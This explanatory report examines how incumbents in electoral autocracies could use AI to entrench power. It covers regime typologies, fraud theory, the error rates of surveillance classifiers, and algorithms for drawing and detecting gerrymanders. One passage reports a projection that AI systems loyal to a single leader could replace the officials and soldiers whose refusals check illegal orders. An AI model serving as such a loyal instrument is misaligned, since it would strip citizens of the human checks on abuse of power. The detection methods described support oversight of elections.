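# How Governments That Keep Elections Could Use AI to Stay in Power

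## Elections that incumbents rarely lose: the background

An incumbent is the person or party that holds executive power when a country calls an election. Many incumbents hold elections on schedule and let several parties stand, but take steps to ensure that they seldom lose. They draw district boundaries in their own favour, campaign with public money and state television, buy or frighten voters, keep strong rivals off the ballot and, in some countries, falsify the count. Nearly all of these methods predate computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make some of them cheaper or more precise. Parties and governments have already used AI in elections, but the evidence on whether it helps incumbents stay in power is scattered across political science, computer science and election law.

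### Competitive and hegemonic regimes

Political scientists use "hybrid regime" as an umbrella term for a political system that combines real elections with authoritarian practice. *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) proposed a narrower category for regimes that are not democratic but in which the opposition can challenge the incumbent and sometimes oust him. Their later book, *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), explains the need for this category by comparing El Salvador, Latvia and Ukraine, which all received the same "partly free" score in 1992–93 from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights. In El Salvador, the army had power over elected politicians. Latvia denied citizenship to people of Russian descent. Ukraine had neither problem, but it is the only one of the three that belongs in the new category, because its incumbents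 abused the state to hold the opposition down.

A competitive authoritarian regime holds elections that are unfair but that the opposition can still win. Levitsky and Way classify a country this way when the incumbent's abuse of the state violates at least one of three standards: free elections, broad civil liberties, and a reasonably level playing field. Some incumbents commit fraud, but not enough to make voting pointless. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, fraud accounted for about a tenth of the vote, which is enough to change a result. Incumbents can also violate these standards without fraud. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, yet the ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as its two main opponents combined. Opposition parties in such regimes can open offices and campaign in public, and they occasionally win, as they did in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991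 and Kenya in 2002.

In a hegemonic electoral regime, the winner is not in doubt. The government regularly bars major candidates, stops the opposition from campaigning publicly, or falsifies so many votes that the official result bears almost no relation to what voters chose. Levitsky and Way give Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War as examples. Elections there were useful to the ruler but did not decide who governed. Officials in a hegemonic regime do not worry about losing an election, whereas officials in a competitive one think defeat is possible and have to work to prevent it.

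Countries move between competitive and full authoritarianism. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) counted 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, including Hungary and Turkey, and judged that Russia and Venezuela had become fully authoritarian by then.

### How many there are depends on the measure

The most widely used current count of these regimes comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts. V-Dem calls them "electoral autocracies". Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018) set out the rules in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*. To count as a democracy, a country must score above 2 on each of two scales from 0 to 4, one for whether its elections are multi-party in practice and one for whether they are free and fair. It must also score above 0.5 on an index from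 0 to 1 that combines 41 indicators of electoral democracy. A country that misses any of these marks is an autocracy, and it is an electoral autocracy if it still holds at least formally multi-party elections for the legislature and the chief executive. The three scholars concede that the 0.5 line is arbitrary.

By these rules, the world had 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 57 were electoral autocracies, home to 46 per cent of the world's population, and 35 were closed autocracies. For 21 countries, the margin of error includes both democracy and autocracy, so the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. V-Dem's best estimate makes Mexico, one of the 21, an electoral autocracy, but it may be a democracy.

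Botswana's classification reflects a deeper disagreement about what to measure. One well-known dataset counts a country as a democracy only if power has changed hands, so it coded Botswana as an autocracy throughout because a single party had won every multi-party election. V-Dem has no such requirement, and Lührmann and colleagues report that Botswana qualified as a liberal democracy in its data in the late 1990s. Levitsky and Way listed the country as competitive authoritarian in 2019; they had earlier found its voting and counting reasonably clean but its playing field uneven. The governing party lost in 2024, after 58 years in power. Until a ruling party loses, a rule based on alternation cannot distinguish a popular party from one that voters cannot remove.

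The V-Dem category also mixes regimes that other scholars keep apart. At the end of 2025 it included Hungary and Turkey, where the opposition had a chance, and Russia and Venezuela, where Levitsky and Way had judged six years earlier that it had none. The Loop's *A 'cat-dog' called electoral autocracy* objects to the term because it groups unlike regimes that share a few features. The objection is a strong one for any study of how incumbents survive, because a tool that tips a close election would greatly help a government that might lose but do little for one that cannot. An average across all 57 countries would hide that difference.

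### Where an incumbent can bend an election

In a 2002 article, Levitsky and Way name four arenas in which an opposition can contest an incumbent's power: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. A government that is vulnerable in one arena can use its control of another to protect itself. In Belarus in 1996, opponents in parliament began to impeach President Lukashenka, and the constitutional court ended the process. In Venezuela in 2003, the electoral authorities rejected the signatures for a recall referendum on President Chávez, which gave him time to rebuild his support and survive the eventual vote. Peru's intelligence service under President Fujimori paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties. Levitsky and Way, who describe all of these cases, add that observers who judge only whether an election was free and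 fair often miss unequal access to media and money, because much of the damage happens between elections.

*The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler 2002) is the standard inventory of ways to manipulate the election itself. It treats a democratic election as a chain of seven conditions, from the powers of the office to what happens after the result, and lists the ways rulers break each one.

| What voters need | How a ruler can take it away | A case from Schedler |
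|---|---|---|
| Offices that carry real power | Keep top posts or whole policy areas outside the reach of elected politicians | The military's reserved powers in Chile after Pinochet |
| A free field of candidates | Ban parties, disqualify rivals, split the opposition | Made-to-measure nationality clauses in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia |
| Knowledge of the alternatives | Restrict speech and assembly, or access to media and money | South-East Asian governments that allowed contests but curbed liberties |
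| The right to vote, in practice | Add or delete names on the rolls, set identification rules that hit some groups harder | The persecution and expulsion of Black citizens in Mauritania |
| Freedom from pressure | Threaten voters or buy them | State violence in Zimbabwe in 2000 |
| An honest count and equal weight | Falsify results, or write rules that turn few votes into many seats | Mexico's "governability clause" |
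| A result that stands | Stop the winners from taking office or from governing | Military guardianship in Portugal after 1974 |

Schedler compares the chain of seven conditions to multiplication by zero, because one gross violation cancels everything else. A perfect count does not make an election democratic if the only serious challenger is in prison. He also admits that no country fully meets all seven, so deciding which violations are gross takes a good deal of judgement.

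Schedler leaves open whether rulers can swap one method for another at will. Mexico's experience suggests that they can, for a time. When the ruling party came under pressure to democratise in the early 1980s, it first turned to fraud. As reforms made the vote count more honest, it relied on state money and the media. When those advantages shrank too, local bosses resorted to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. Schedler does not know whether other countries follow the same order. If they do, a reform or technology that blocks one method may just lead the incumbent to use the next.

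### From votes to seats

Some of the best evidence on computers and elections concerns the rules that convert votes into seats. In a single-member district, the voters of one area elect one representative, usually whoever gets the most votes, and votes for the other candidates win no seats there. Under a party list, people vote for a party across a region or the whole country, and each party receives seats roughly in proportion to its votes. Some countries, including Hungary and Russia, elect part of their parliament each way.

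District boundaries matter a great deal in systems with single-member districts and hardly at all under proportional representation. For example, suppose fifty voters are divided into five districts of ten, and twenty of them support the governing party. If the boundaries give that party six supporters in each of three districts and one in each of the other two, it wins three of the five seats with 40 per cent of the vote. Under a proportional list, it would win two. Drawing boundaries to gain seats is called gerrymandering. Governments can get a similar result through malapportionment, which means making districts very unequal in population. Schedler reports that incumbents in Kenya, the Gambia and Malaysia relied on both practices. Mexico's governability clause guaranteed the ruling party a majority in the legislature with little more than a third of the vote, however the districts were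 drawn.

### Winning often and entrenchment

Entrenchment here means changes that make an incumbent's removal by election lastingly less likely, whatever voters come to want. Repeated wins do not count as entrenchment if they come from a party's popularity or its opponents' weakness. Every democracy gives incumbents some advantage, through patronage jobs, local spending and easier access to journalists, so Levitsky and Way set strict conditions for calling a playing field uneven. The government must widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends and systematically favour itself, and this must seriously harm the opposition's ability to organise and compete.

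A government entrenches itself by increasing the swing needed to remove it. Suppose a government in a two-party contest loses its majority if it falls below 50 per cent of the vote. It then redraws the districts so that it would keep its majority with as little as 45 per cent. It is now entrenched, even if it goes on winning 55 per cent and never needs the new map. Repeated victories are therefore weak evidence of entrenchment, and a single defeat does not disprove it. Levitsky and Way wrote in 2020 that Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, had gerrymandered districts to lock in its control of parliament. Fidesz still lost in 2026, because the swing against it was large enough to overcome that advantage.

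The word "lastingly" excludes much of what people fear from AI. A forged recording of a candidate, released two days before the vote, might decide an election, but by itself it would leave the next election as open as before. It contributes to entrenchment only if the winner then uses the office to change the rules, or if the government can keep using such forgeries while preventing others from doing the same. Persuasion is harder to classify because it changes what voters want. A government that wins people over with better advertisements has competed fairly, at least if its rivals can advertise too. If it also closes the channels through which voters would hear the other side, it has broken a link in Schedler's chain, and its popularity no longer shows much about what voters would choose with fuller information.

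### What counts as AI

Here, AI means systems that predict, optimise or generate content from data. Prediction estimates something unknown from past cases. For example, a campaign can score every registered voter by how likely they are to turn out, then use the scores to decide whom to visit. Optimisation searches a huge number of arrangements for the one that best meets a goal within set limits, such as the lawful district map that gives a party the most seats. Generation produces new text, images, sound or video, such as a campaign message written in each recipient's language and style. Campaigns can combine these, for example by predicting which voters are wavering and then generating a message for each of them.

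Databases, phone apps and cameras are digital tools, but they are not AI in themselves. If a camera in a polling station records who came in, software that recognises the faces in the footage is predictive AI, but the camera is not. The distinction matters because much of what commentators call AI in elections involves only simple tools such as spreadsheets and lists of telephone numbers.

*Alternatives to Liberal Democracy and the Role of AI* (Fink-Hafner, 2025) groups the uses of AI in elections by whether they occur before, on or after polling day, and argues that misuse of the technology has so far mostly benefited illiberal politics. Because the paper is a review of academic literature and election reports, it provides evidence about whom the misuse has helped, but much less about how many votes or seats changed hands. It also excludes authoritarian regimes, which include many of the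 governments that have gone furthest in controlling elections.

Schedler's 2002 menu of manipulation describes rulers who relied on police, payrolls, printed voter rolls and broadcast television. If a government that has AI tools wins an unfair election today, the tools may have contributed little. Claims about AI and incumbents therefore need sorting by the evidence for them. Some describe a system that a government or party demonstrably used. Others describe ordinary digital or paper practices under a newer name, and many are projections of what a government could do with existing tools.

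## Theory: why rulers hold elections and what AI would change

Few incumbents who want to stay in office stop holding elections. Higashijima reports in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that only 17 per cent of autocracies held no national elections in 2008. About 70 per cent let several parties or candidates compete, up from about 20 per cent in 1975. Foreign pressure accounts for part of this rise. Political scientists also think elections help rulers stay in power, for reasons that are relevant to what AI could add.

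### What rulers get from elections

When a ruler represses his opponents, people hide their opinions for fear of punishment, so he has trouble telling who supports him. Rivals cannot judge his strength either, and may risk a coup or an uprising. Elections provide some of this missing information. A big win shows rivals that the ruler is hard to beat, and the results show him where his support is weak and which local officials failed to bring out voters. Elections also force opposition parties to decide whether to take part, which often divides moderates from radicals.

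The more a ruler cheats, the less he gains from holding an election, because a faked result is poor evidence of anyone's popularity. If he cheats less, he may win narrowly or lose. Higashijima calls this trade-off the electoral dilemma and argues that how a ruler handles it depends on his resources. A ruler who can win votes with jobs, public spending and oil money can risk a fairly clean election, while a poorer ruler has to cheat to get a large majority.

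Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan illustrate the difference. As Kazakhstan's resource wealth grew, President Nazarbaev relied less on blatant fraud and moved to proportional representation. The 2007 election was still far from clean, but his government needed less fraud to win, and no protests followed. President Akaev of Kyrgyzstan, short of money and facing a stronger opposition, relied on fraud in 2005. One dataset records 140 protests after that election, and Akaev lost power.

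### Why win by more than necessary

Many rulers cheat even when the race isn't close, and by far more than they need to win. In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, Simpser (2013) argues that a huge victory makes the incumbent look strong to civil servants, politicians, unions and business owners as well as to voters. An official who expects the same party to govern for decades has little reason to help its opponents. Extra votes can therefore make governing easier and discourage future challengers, even if they don't change who wins.

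Higashijima discusses other scholars, Magaloni and Geddes, who think a large majority shows strength only when the election was fairly honest. Simpser replies that even blatant fraud can show strength, because organising it takes effort and the cooperation of many people. Higashijima's data on authoritarian elections suggest that some audiences react to the margin and others to fraud. Leaders tended to fall, through coups or surprise defeats, after elections with margins below the average of about 45 points, regardless of the level of fraud, while protests were more likely after extensive fraud, even when the margin was large. These are correlations, and a ruler who is already weak may both cheat more and attract more protest.

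If Simpser is right that a rigged majority impresses people because thousands of officials had to work for it, a majority that a few technicians could produce with AI would impress them less. It might still decide who holds office, but it would be weaker evidence that officials obey the ruler.

### Managed information instead of terror

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) argues that many modern rulers survive by convincing citizens that they are competent rather than by frightening them, as earlier dictators did. In its model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and only a small informed elite can tell which. The public overthrows him if it concludes that he is incompetent. The elite can try to warn the public, but the ruler can censor the warnings, buy the elite's silence or issue propaganda. All three cost money that he could have spent on living standards. *How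 Modern Dictators Survive*, also by Guriev and Treisman, shows that an incompetent ruler can last as long as economic shocks are not too large.

Their records of autocrats who held power for at least five years fit this account. Some 62 per cent of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of the 1970s group to 16 per cent of the 2000s group. Over roughly the same period, rulers put more effort into managing elections. The share of elections in non-democracies with allegations of pro-government media bias rose from 35 per cent in the early 1990s to 58 per cent in 2012. Survey data also support the idea of an informed elite, since highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more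 critical of their government than other citizens.

Guriev and Treisman are more cautious about why violence declined. They credit rising education especially, along with foreign ties and new media, but do not claim to have proved the cause. Open violence can backfire. Of 46 crackdowns between 1989 and 2011 that killed more than 25 people at unarmed protests, 30 per cent set off wider mobilisation and 17 per cent led members of the security forces to defect. More than half did neither, so violence remains an option for rulers. Turkey may have returned to open repression after the failed coup of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands.

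AI suits this style of rule. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, identifies the main novelty as automated predictions and messages tailored to each person, which let autocrats control people more cheaply and less visibly. In Guriev and Treisman's model, cheaper propaganda and censorship would leave more money for living standards, so an incompetent ruler could survive a deeper economic slump. But cheap tools would also help the informed elite warn the public, so the ruler gains most if he controls the channels of communication as well as the messages.

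### Fraud needs many hands

Stuffing ballot boxes, buying votes and arresting candidates all require willing people. Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, point out that local operatives commit most fraud, and that their interests differ from the incumbent's. Suppose an official who cheats gets a reward worth $1,000 if the incumbent wins and a penalty worth $4,000 if the incumbent loses. He can expect to gain by cheating only if he thinks the incumbent has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. Officials who hear the same news will tend to make the same choice, so an incumbent gets more fraud than he needs when he is safe and too little when he is threatened.

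This gives a second explanation for huge majorities. Simpser argues that the ruler wants an oversized win, but Rundlett and Svolik suggest that the ruler may be unable to stop thousands of officials from inflating the vote to prove their usefulness. Rundlett and Svolik found preliminary support for this in precinct results from Russia's 2011 and 2012 elections, though inflated majorities like Russia's could have both causes.

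Some officials also cheat less when they think someone might check. For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long ran a nationwide controlled trial during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Announcing a new monitoring technology reduced the theft of election materials by about 60 per cent and the votes recorded for candidates with ties to election officials by about 25 per cent.

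Fear of losing a career or going to prison can deter people from following illegal orders, but it cannot deter software. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has long limited what rulers can do. AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that limit by replacing these people. The paper presents this as a projection that requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. It adds that AI systems will not be loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law.

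A government could use AI to replace some of the people involved in an unfair election long before it could replace an army. Desk work is the easiest to automate, such as reading social media posts, sorting voters into groups, writing propaganda and drafting criminal charges. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes surveillance possible with much less money and labour. Voting on paper is harder to automate because people have to hand out the ballots, count them and sign the results, often in front of opposition observers. Police officers also still have to make the arrests. AI would therefore remove some chances for people to refuse orders or leak information, but to remove the rest, a ruler would need to change how people vote or who enforces the law.

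### The threshold problem

A government that hands work to software also has to accept the software's errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that these errors limit AI's usefulness as a tool of control. A predictive system gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. The government will punish many loyal or harmless people if it sets that threshold low, and miss real opponents if it sets it high.

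The difficulty is that protest organisers are rare. Suppose a government searches a million people for 1,000 organisers, using a classifier that correctly flags 95 per cent of organisers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 950 organisers and 49,950 of the other 999,000 people, so fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged would be organisers. The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold, with invented but plausible error rates.

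| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (flags 99% of organisers, 20% of others) | 990 | 10 | 199,800 | 0.5% |
| Middle (95% and 5%) | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Strict (60% and 0.5%) | 600 | 400 | 4,995 | 10.7% |

The arithmetic alone does not prove Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that better AI cannot solve this problem. A system that still caught 950 organisers but wrongly flagged only one other person in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, so nine out of ten people on the list would be organisers. A government can also check the first list with a second test, which helps a great deal if the two tests make different mistakes but very little if both rely on the same misleading data.

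Their stronger arguments are about the data. People who know what a system looks for use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats. Local officials also distort the figures, hiding unrest or exaggerating threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. A model trained on such data can score higher on accuracy tests and still miss what people are planning.

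Their main example is China, where a "Health Code" app used during the pandemic gave people a colour that decided whether they could travel or leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Officials chose those people deliberately, so the case shows how a government can abuse an automated system but is little evidence about prediction errors. Iran is a better test of the limits of AI. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women without headscarves, yet millions of people joined protests in January 2026, and the government used live ammunition and foreign militias to put the protests down.

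Neither country holds elections that an opposition can win. In countries that do, the rarity problem is smaller because opposition candidates and organisers work in public, so the government often knows their names already. If the government searched only 10,000 party members, including all 1,000 organisers, the same 95 per cent classifier would flag 950 organisers and 450 other members. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying known people than at finding unknown ones. In 2019, for instance, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration. He later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights.

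Rarity matters even less when a party sorts ordinary voters. If 500,000 of a million voters oppose the government, a 95 per cent accurate classifier flags 475,000 of them correctly and 25,000 other people by mistake. Mistakenly sending someone a leaflet also does far less harm than wrongly arresting them. The threshold dilemma is therefore a serious obstacle to finding hidden dissidents, but a minor one for a campaign deciding whom to persuade or discourage.

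### When fear is the aim

A ruler may not mind punishing innocent people if his aim is to frighten everyone. Guriev and Treisman note that traditional dictators often made punishments horrifying because they caught few of their opponents. AI can spread the same fear without catching anyone, since people who believe a system sees everything may censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

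Fear still depends on some link between behaviour and punishment. In the middle row of the table, an organiser is 19 times as likely to appear on the list as anyone else, so keeping quiet is still safer despite nearly 50,000 mistakes. As that ratio falls towards one, obedience offers less protection and people have less to lose by protesting. The bluff also weakens when people see the system fail.

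Errors do more harm to a ruler who wants to look like a competent democrat, because he cannot jail 50,000 people in every million and keep up that image. He can get away with more mistakes if he uses milder, less visible penalties that are easier to explain away, such as a lost job, a refused travel document or a few hours in custody before a rally. Guriev and Treisman report that recent autocrats favour such methods, and that new surveillance technology has made it easier to pick out troublemakers in advance.

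### What a ruler learns from a vote he has bent

Some forms of manipulation destroy more information than others. Gerrymandering changes who wins seats but leaves the parties' vote totals visible. Intimidation and successful persuasion also leave the count accurate, but the ruler cannot tell how people would vote without the threats or the messages. Ballot stuffing corrupts the count itself. A ruler could read the true results in private and publish different ones, but Higashijima warns that this kind of tampering is especially likely to provoke protests. If local officials add the false votes, the central government may never see a true count.

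When this happens, governments know less about which places to reward. In Serbia under Slobodan Milošević, Higashijima notes, the authorities were less likely to allocate public jobs according to party strength after the opposition boycotted an election.

Surveillance might fill the gap. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) that authoritarian governments already use secret opinion polls and petition systems to find out what people think. AI could draw similar estimates from posts, purchases and movements. But Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression watch what they say, so the data contain less useful information and the AI performs worse. Training on posts from freer countries could help, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes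 that political language inside China often differs from that on Western platforms.

By the same reasoning, surveillance should work better in a hybrid regime, where people can still criticise the government fairly openly. The ruler could then use it to learn part of what he would learn from an honest vote count. He would still need elections as a public display of strength, because a private estimate of his popularity cannot deter a general or a rival who never sees it.

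Better private information could still change how a ruler approaches the next election. In Higashijima's account, rulers get into trouble when they misjudge their own support and cheat so much that they provoke protests, or so little that they reveal their weakness. Accurate surveillance data would make both mistakes less likely. A popular ruler could hold a cleaner election with less fear of losing, while an unpopular one could falsify the count and still know how much support he had.

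## Computation: drawing districts for partisan gain and detecting it

Computers are better suited to drawing districts than to most other ways of manipulating an election. A mapmaker has population figures and past results for every neighbourhood, a short list of legal rules, and the simple goal of winning seats. The job takes only a few people, whereas ballot stuffing can take thousands. But courts and researchers can use nearly the same software to check whether a map is unusual, so faster computers help both the people who draw maps and the people who check them.

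### Districts as groups of points

Redistricting software assigns small geographic units, such as census blocks or voting precincts, to districts. It stores the units as a graph, in which each point represents a unit and a link joins two units that share a border. *Census Dual Graphs* (Anderson, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American state's graph of census blocks has almost 165,000 points. A districting plan divides the points into as many groups as there are seats.

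Each district must be contiguous, meaning that a person could travel between any two parts of it without leaving it. Districts must also have nearly equal populations. If a state has P residents and d districts, and the rules allow a deviation of ε, every district must have between (1 − ε)P/d and (1 + ε)P/d residents. Iowa had 3,190,369 people and four seats after the 2020 census, so its ideal district has 797,592 people. State law allows a deviation of 1 per cent, or about 8,000 people, according to *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (Wang and Merrill, 2025). Many states also want compact districts, and Iowa forbids splitting a county between districts.

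These rules still leave more possible plans for a state than there are atoms in the universe, as Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*. A party that controls the process can therefore obey every rule and still have an enormous number of plans to choose from.

### Packing, cracking and the dummymander

Mapmakers gain seats by packing and cracking. Packing puts many of the opponent's supporters into a few districts, which the opponent wins with far more votes than it needs. Cracking spreads the rest over many districts, where they are too few to win.

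Suppose a state has ten districts of 100 voters, and 450 of the 1,000 voters support the governing party. A greedy mapmaker packs the opposition into three districts, where the governing party gets only 24 votes each, and cracks its remaining voters across the other seven, which the governing party wins by 54 to 46. The governing party takes seven seats with 45 per cent of the vote. A cautious mapmaker packs four districts, again leaving the governing party 24 votes in each, and the party wins the other six by 59 to 41.

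The table shows what happens if voters then turn against the government by the same number of points in every district.

| Governing party's overall vote | Seats on the greedy map | Seats on the cautious map |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7 | 6 |
| 42% | 7 | 6 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 |
| 37% | 0 | 6 |
| 35% | 0 | 0 |

A loss of five points takes the greedy map from seven seats to none. Political scientists call a map that backfires on its makers a dummymander. The calculation assumes uniform swing, meaning an equal shift in every district. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the usual assumption in practice. Real swings vary from place to place, so a government would lose its thin majorities a few at a time. Small shifts can still move many seats. Republicans won three of Iowa's four House seats in 2016 with 54.7 per cent of the two-party vote. In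 2018, on the same map, they won one seat with 48.0 per cent.

The cautious map yields fewer seats but entrenches the government more. The government can keep its majority with as little as 36 per cent of the vote on the cautious map, compared with 41 per cent on the greedy one. The number of extra seats a map yields in one election is therefore a poor measure of how hard the government will be to remove.

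### How computers search for maps

Finding the best possible map for a given goal is NP-hard, which means no known method is both fast and guaranteed to find it every time. Mapmakers don't need that guarantee, because a very good map serves them nearly as well as the best one. Researchers have used computers to optimise districts since the 1960s.

One long-established method, integer programming, turns the map into a list of yes-or-no questions about whether each unit belongs to a given district. Mathematical constraints require every unit to belong to exactly one district, each district's population to fall within the limits, and each unit to touch another unit of the same district that lies closer to the district's centre, which guarantees contiguity. A solver then looks for the answers that score best on the chosen goal.

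Drawing districts for a whole state is usually too large a problem to solve at once. Brous and Shmoys (2025), in *Optimizing Districting Plans to Maximize Majority-Minority Districts via IPs and Local Search*, split the state into smaller and smaller regions in several different ways, which produces a large pool of possible districts. A second integer program then picks the best set of districts that fit together. They improve this plan by local search, redrawing a few neighbouring districts at a time and keeping the new version only if it scores higher. On a laptop, generating a plan took between four minutes and five and a half hours on average, depending on the state and the goal, and local search took up to four hours more.

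They aimed to draw as many districts as possible in which a minority group forms the majority. Lawyers use such maps in cases under the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections, to show that a state could have drawn more of these districts. But the method works for almost any goal that can be added up district by district, so a party could use it to maximize the number of seats it expects to win.

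Other methods take a random walk from one lawful map to the next. The most widely used is recombination, or ReCom. Gold (2026), in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, describes a single step as follows:

1. Pick two districts at random. If they do not touch, keep the map as it is.
2. Merge them, and draw a random spanning tree over the merged area. This is a set of links that connects all the units without forming any loops.
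3. Look for a link whose removal would cut the tree into two parts with nearly equal populations.
4. If there is one, make the two parts the new districts. If not, keep the old ones.

Reversible ReCom, the version Gold studies, also rejects some new maps at random so that researchers know how likely each map is in the long run. Older random walks moved one unit at a time between neighbouring districts and could take millions of steps to reach a substantially different map, while ReCom can do so in a few.

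ReCom does not use voting data, but a small addition makes it partisan. In *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020) take a few random steps, pick the most extreme map from that short burst, and start again from there. An alternative is a continuous biased walk, which always accepts a map that is better for the party and accepts a worse one with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. Clark and colleagues tried both on North Carolina, using votes from the 2016 presidential election. Both methods reached about the same level of partisan advantage, but short bursts took 11,000 steps and the biased walk took 21,000.

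Short bursts also show how much the choice of map can affect the result. *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett, 2024) applied them to Texas, using votes from a 2014 Senate race, when the state had 36 House seats. With the same votes, Republicans won 34 seats on one map and 20 on another. A real mapmaker would have less freedom, because these maps let district populations deviate from the ideal by up to 5 per cent, while Iowa's actual districts are within 0.01 per cent of it.

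### Testing a map against an ensemble

If ReCom runs without a partisan goal, it produces a map ensemble, a large sample of lawful maps to compare with the real one. The analyst adds up past votes in each simulated district and counts the seats each party would have won under each map. If the real map gives the governing party more seats than nearly every map in the ensemble, chance and geography are unlikely to explain the difference.

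This comparison is fairer than asking whether a party's share of seats matches its share of votes. Republicans have won about 30 per cent of the vote in several Massachusetts elections, but their supporters were spread so evenly that no map could have given them a single House seat. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) argues that the opposite of a gerrymandered map is one drawn without gerrymandering, whether or not its results are proportional.

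Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, applied the idea to the whole US House, with 5,000 simulated plans per state. They detected gerrymanders in 15 states after the 2020 census, compared with 11 after the 2010 census. Eight of the 15 favoured Republicans and seven favoured Democrats, so much of the effect cancelled out nationally. Republicans would still have had an advantage of about ten seats in an evenly split election, but nearly all of it came from where voters live. Gerrymandering's larger effect was to reduce competition. The real maps had 34 seats with an expected margin below five points, compared with about 50 in the simulated maps. These figures predate the redrawing of 2025 and 2026, which began when Texas Republicans sought up to five more seats.

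An ensemble can also measure entrenchment directly. In *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin*, Mattingly (2017) compared the map of the state's lower house with 19,184 alternatives to find the share of the vote Republicans needed for an even chance of a majority. That share was somewhat below 50 per cent on most of the alternatives, because of where people live, and much lower still on the real map.

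Courts and commissions have used these methods. In 2018, Pennsylvania's courts threw out the state's congressional map in a case where the expert evidence included a test based on random walks. Colorado's redistricting commission hired mathematicians to build ensembles while it drew its maps, and later used their analysis to defend the maps before the state's supreme court, according to *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026).

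### Iowa's rejected map

In Iowa, non-partisan civil servants draft the congressional map, and the legislature can only accept or reject the first two drafts. In 2021 the Republican majority rejected the first draft and passed the second. Republicans then won all four seats in 2022 and 2024.

Wang and Merrill built 215 alternative maps from Iowa's 99 counties. Their program starts with every county as its own district, merges neighbours until four districts remain, and then moves counties between districts until the populations balance. Democrats would have won at least one seat in 30.7 per cent of the maps with votes from the 2024 presidential race, and in 53.0 per cent with votes from the 2022 congressional races. A Republican sweep was therefore a normal result for a map drawn without regard to party, and the enacted map is not an outlier.

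The rejected draft would have produced one Democratic seat with either set of votes. Republicans had complained that its districts were unequal in population and not compact enough. But the districts in both drafts had almost perfectly equal populations, and the rejected draft did better on three of four measures of compactness. Wang and Merrill conclude that the legislature rejected it for partisan reasons.

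An outlier test cannot detect this kind of advantage because it examines the map, not how politicians chose it. If each draft were a random pick from the 215 maps, a single draft would have a 47 per cent chance of giving Republicans all four seats on the 2022 figures. If politicians could reject one draft and take the next, that chance would rise to 72 per cent without anyone drawing an unusual map.

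The Iowa figures also depend heavily on which election supplies the votes. This is even clearer in New Hampshire, which in 2020 chose a Republican governor by over 30 points and a Democratic president by 7. *Free Elections in the Free State* (McWhorter and DeFord, 2025) therefore used votes from eight elections to compare the state's enacted maps with ensembles of millions of plans. Relative to the ensembles, the enacted maps helped Republicans in close elections and Democrats in landslides. With the votes from the 2016 and 2020 presidential races, which Democrats won in the state, Republicans would have kept their state senate majority. Averaging the results from all eight elections would partly hide the advantage in close elections, which is the most useful kind for a party that wants to stay in power.

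### The efficiency gap and its failures

An ensemble takes expertise and computing time, so many reformers would prefer a single number that anyone can calculate. The best known is the efficiency gap, which counts wasted votes. All votes for a losing candidate count as wasted, and so do a winner's votes beyond half of those cast. For parties A and B:

Efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) / total votes

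A positive result means the map favours A. On the greedy map above, the governing party wastes 100 votes and the opposition 400, so the gap is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Stephanopoulos and McGhee, who proposed the measure, suggested treating a map as suspect at 8 per cent. If the governing party then loses five points in every district, the same map produces a gap of 30 per cent in the opposition's favour.

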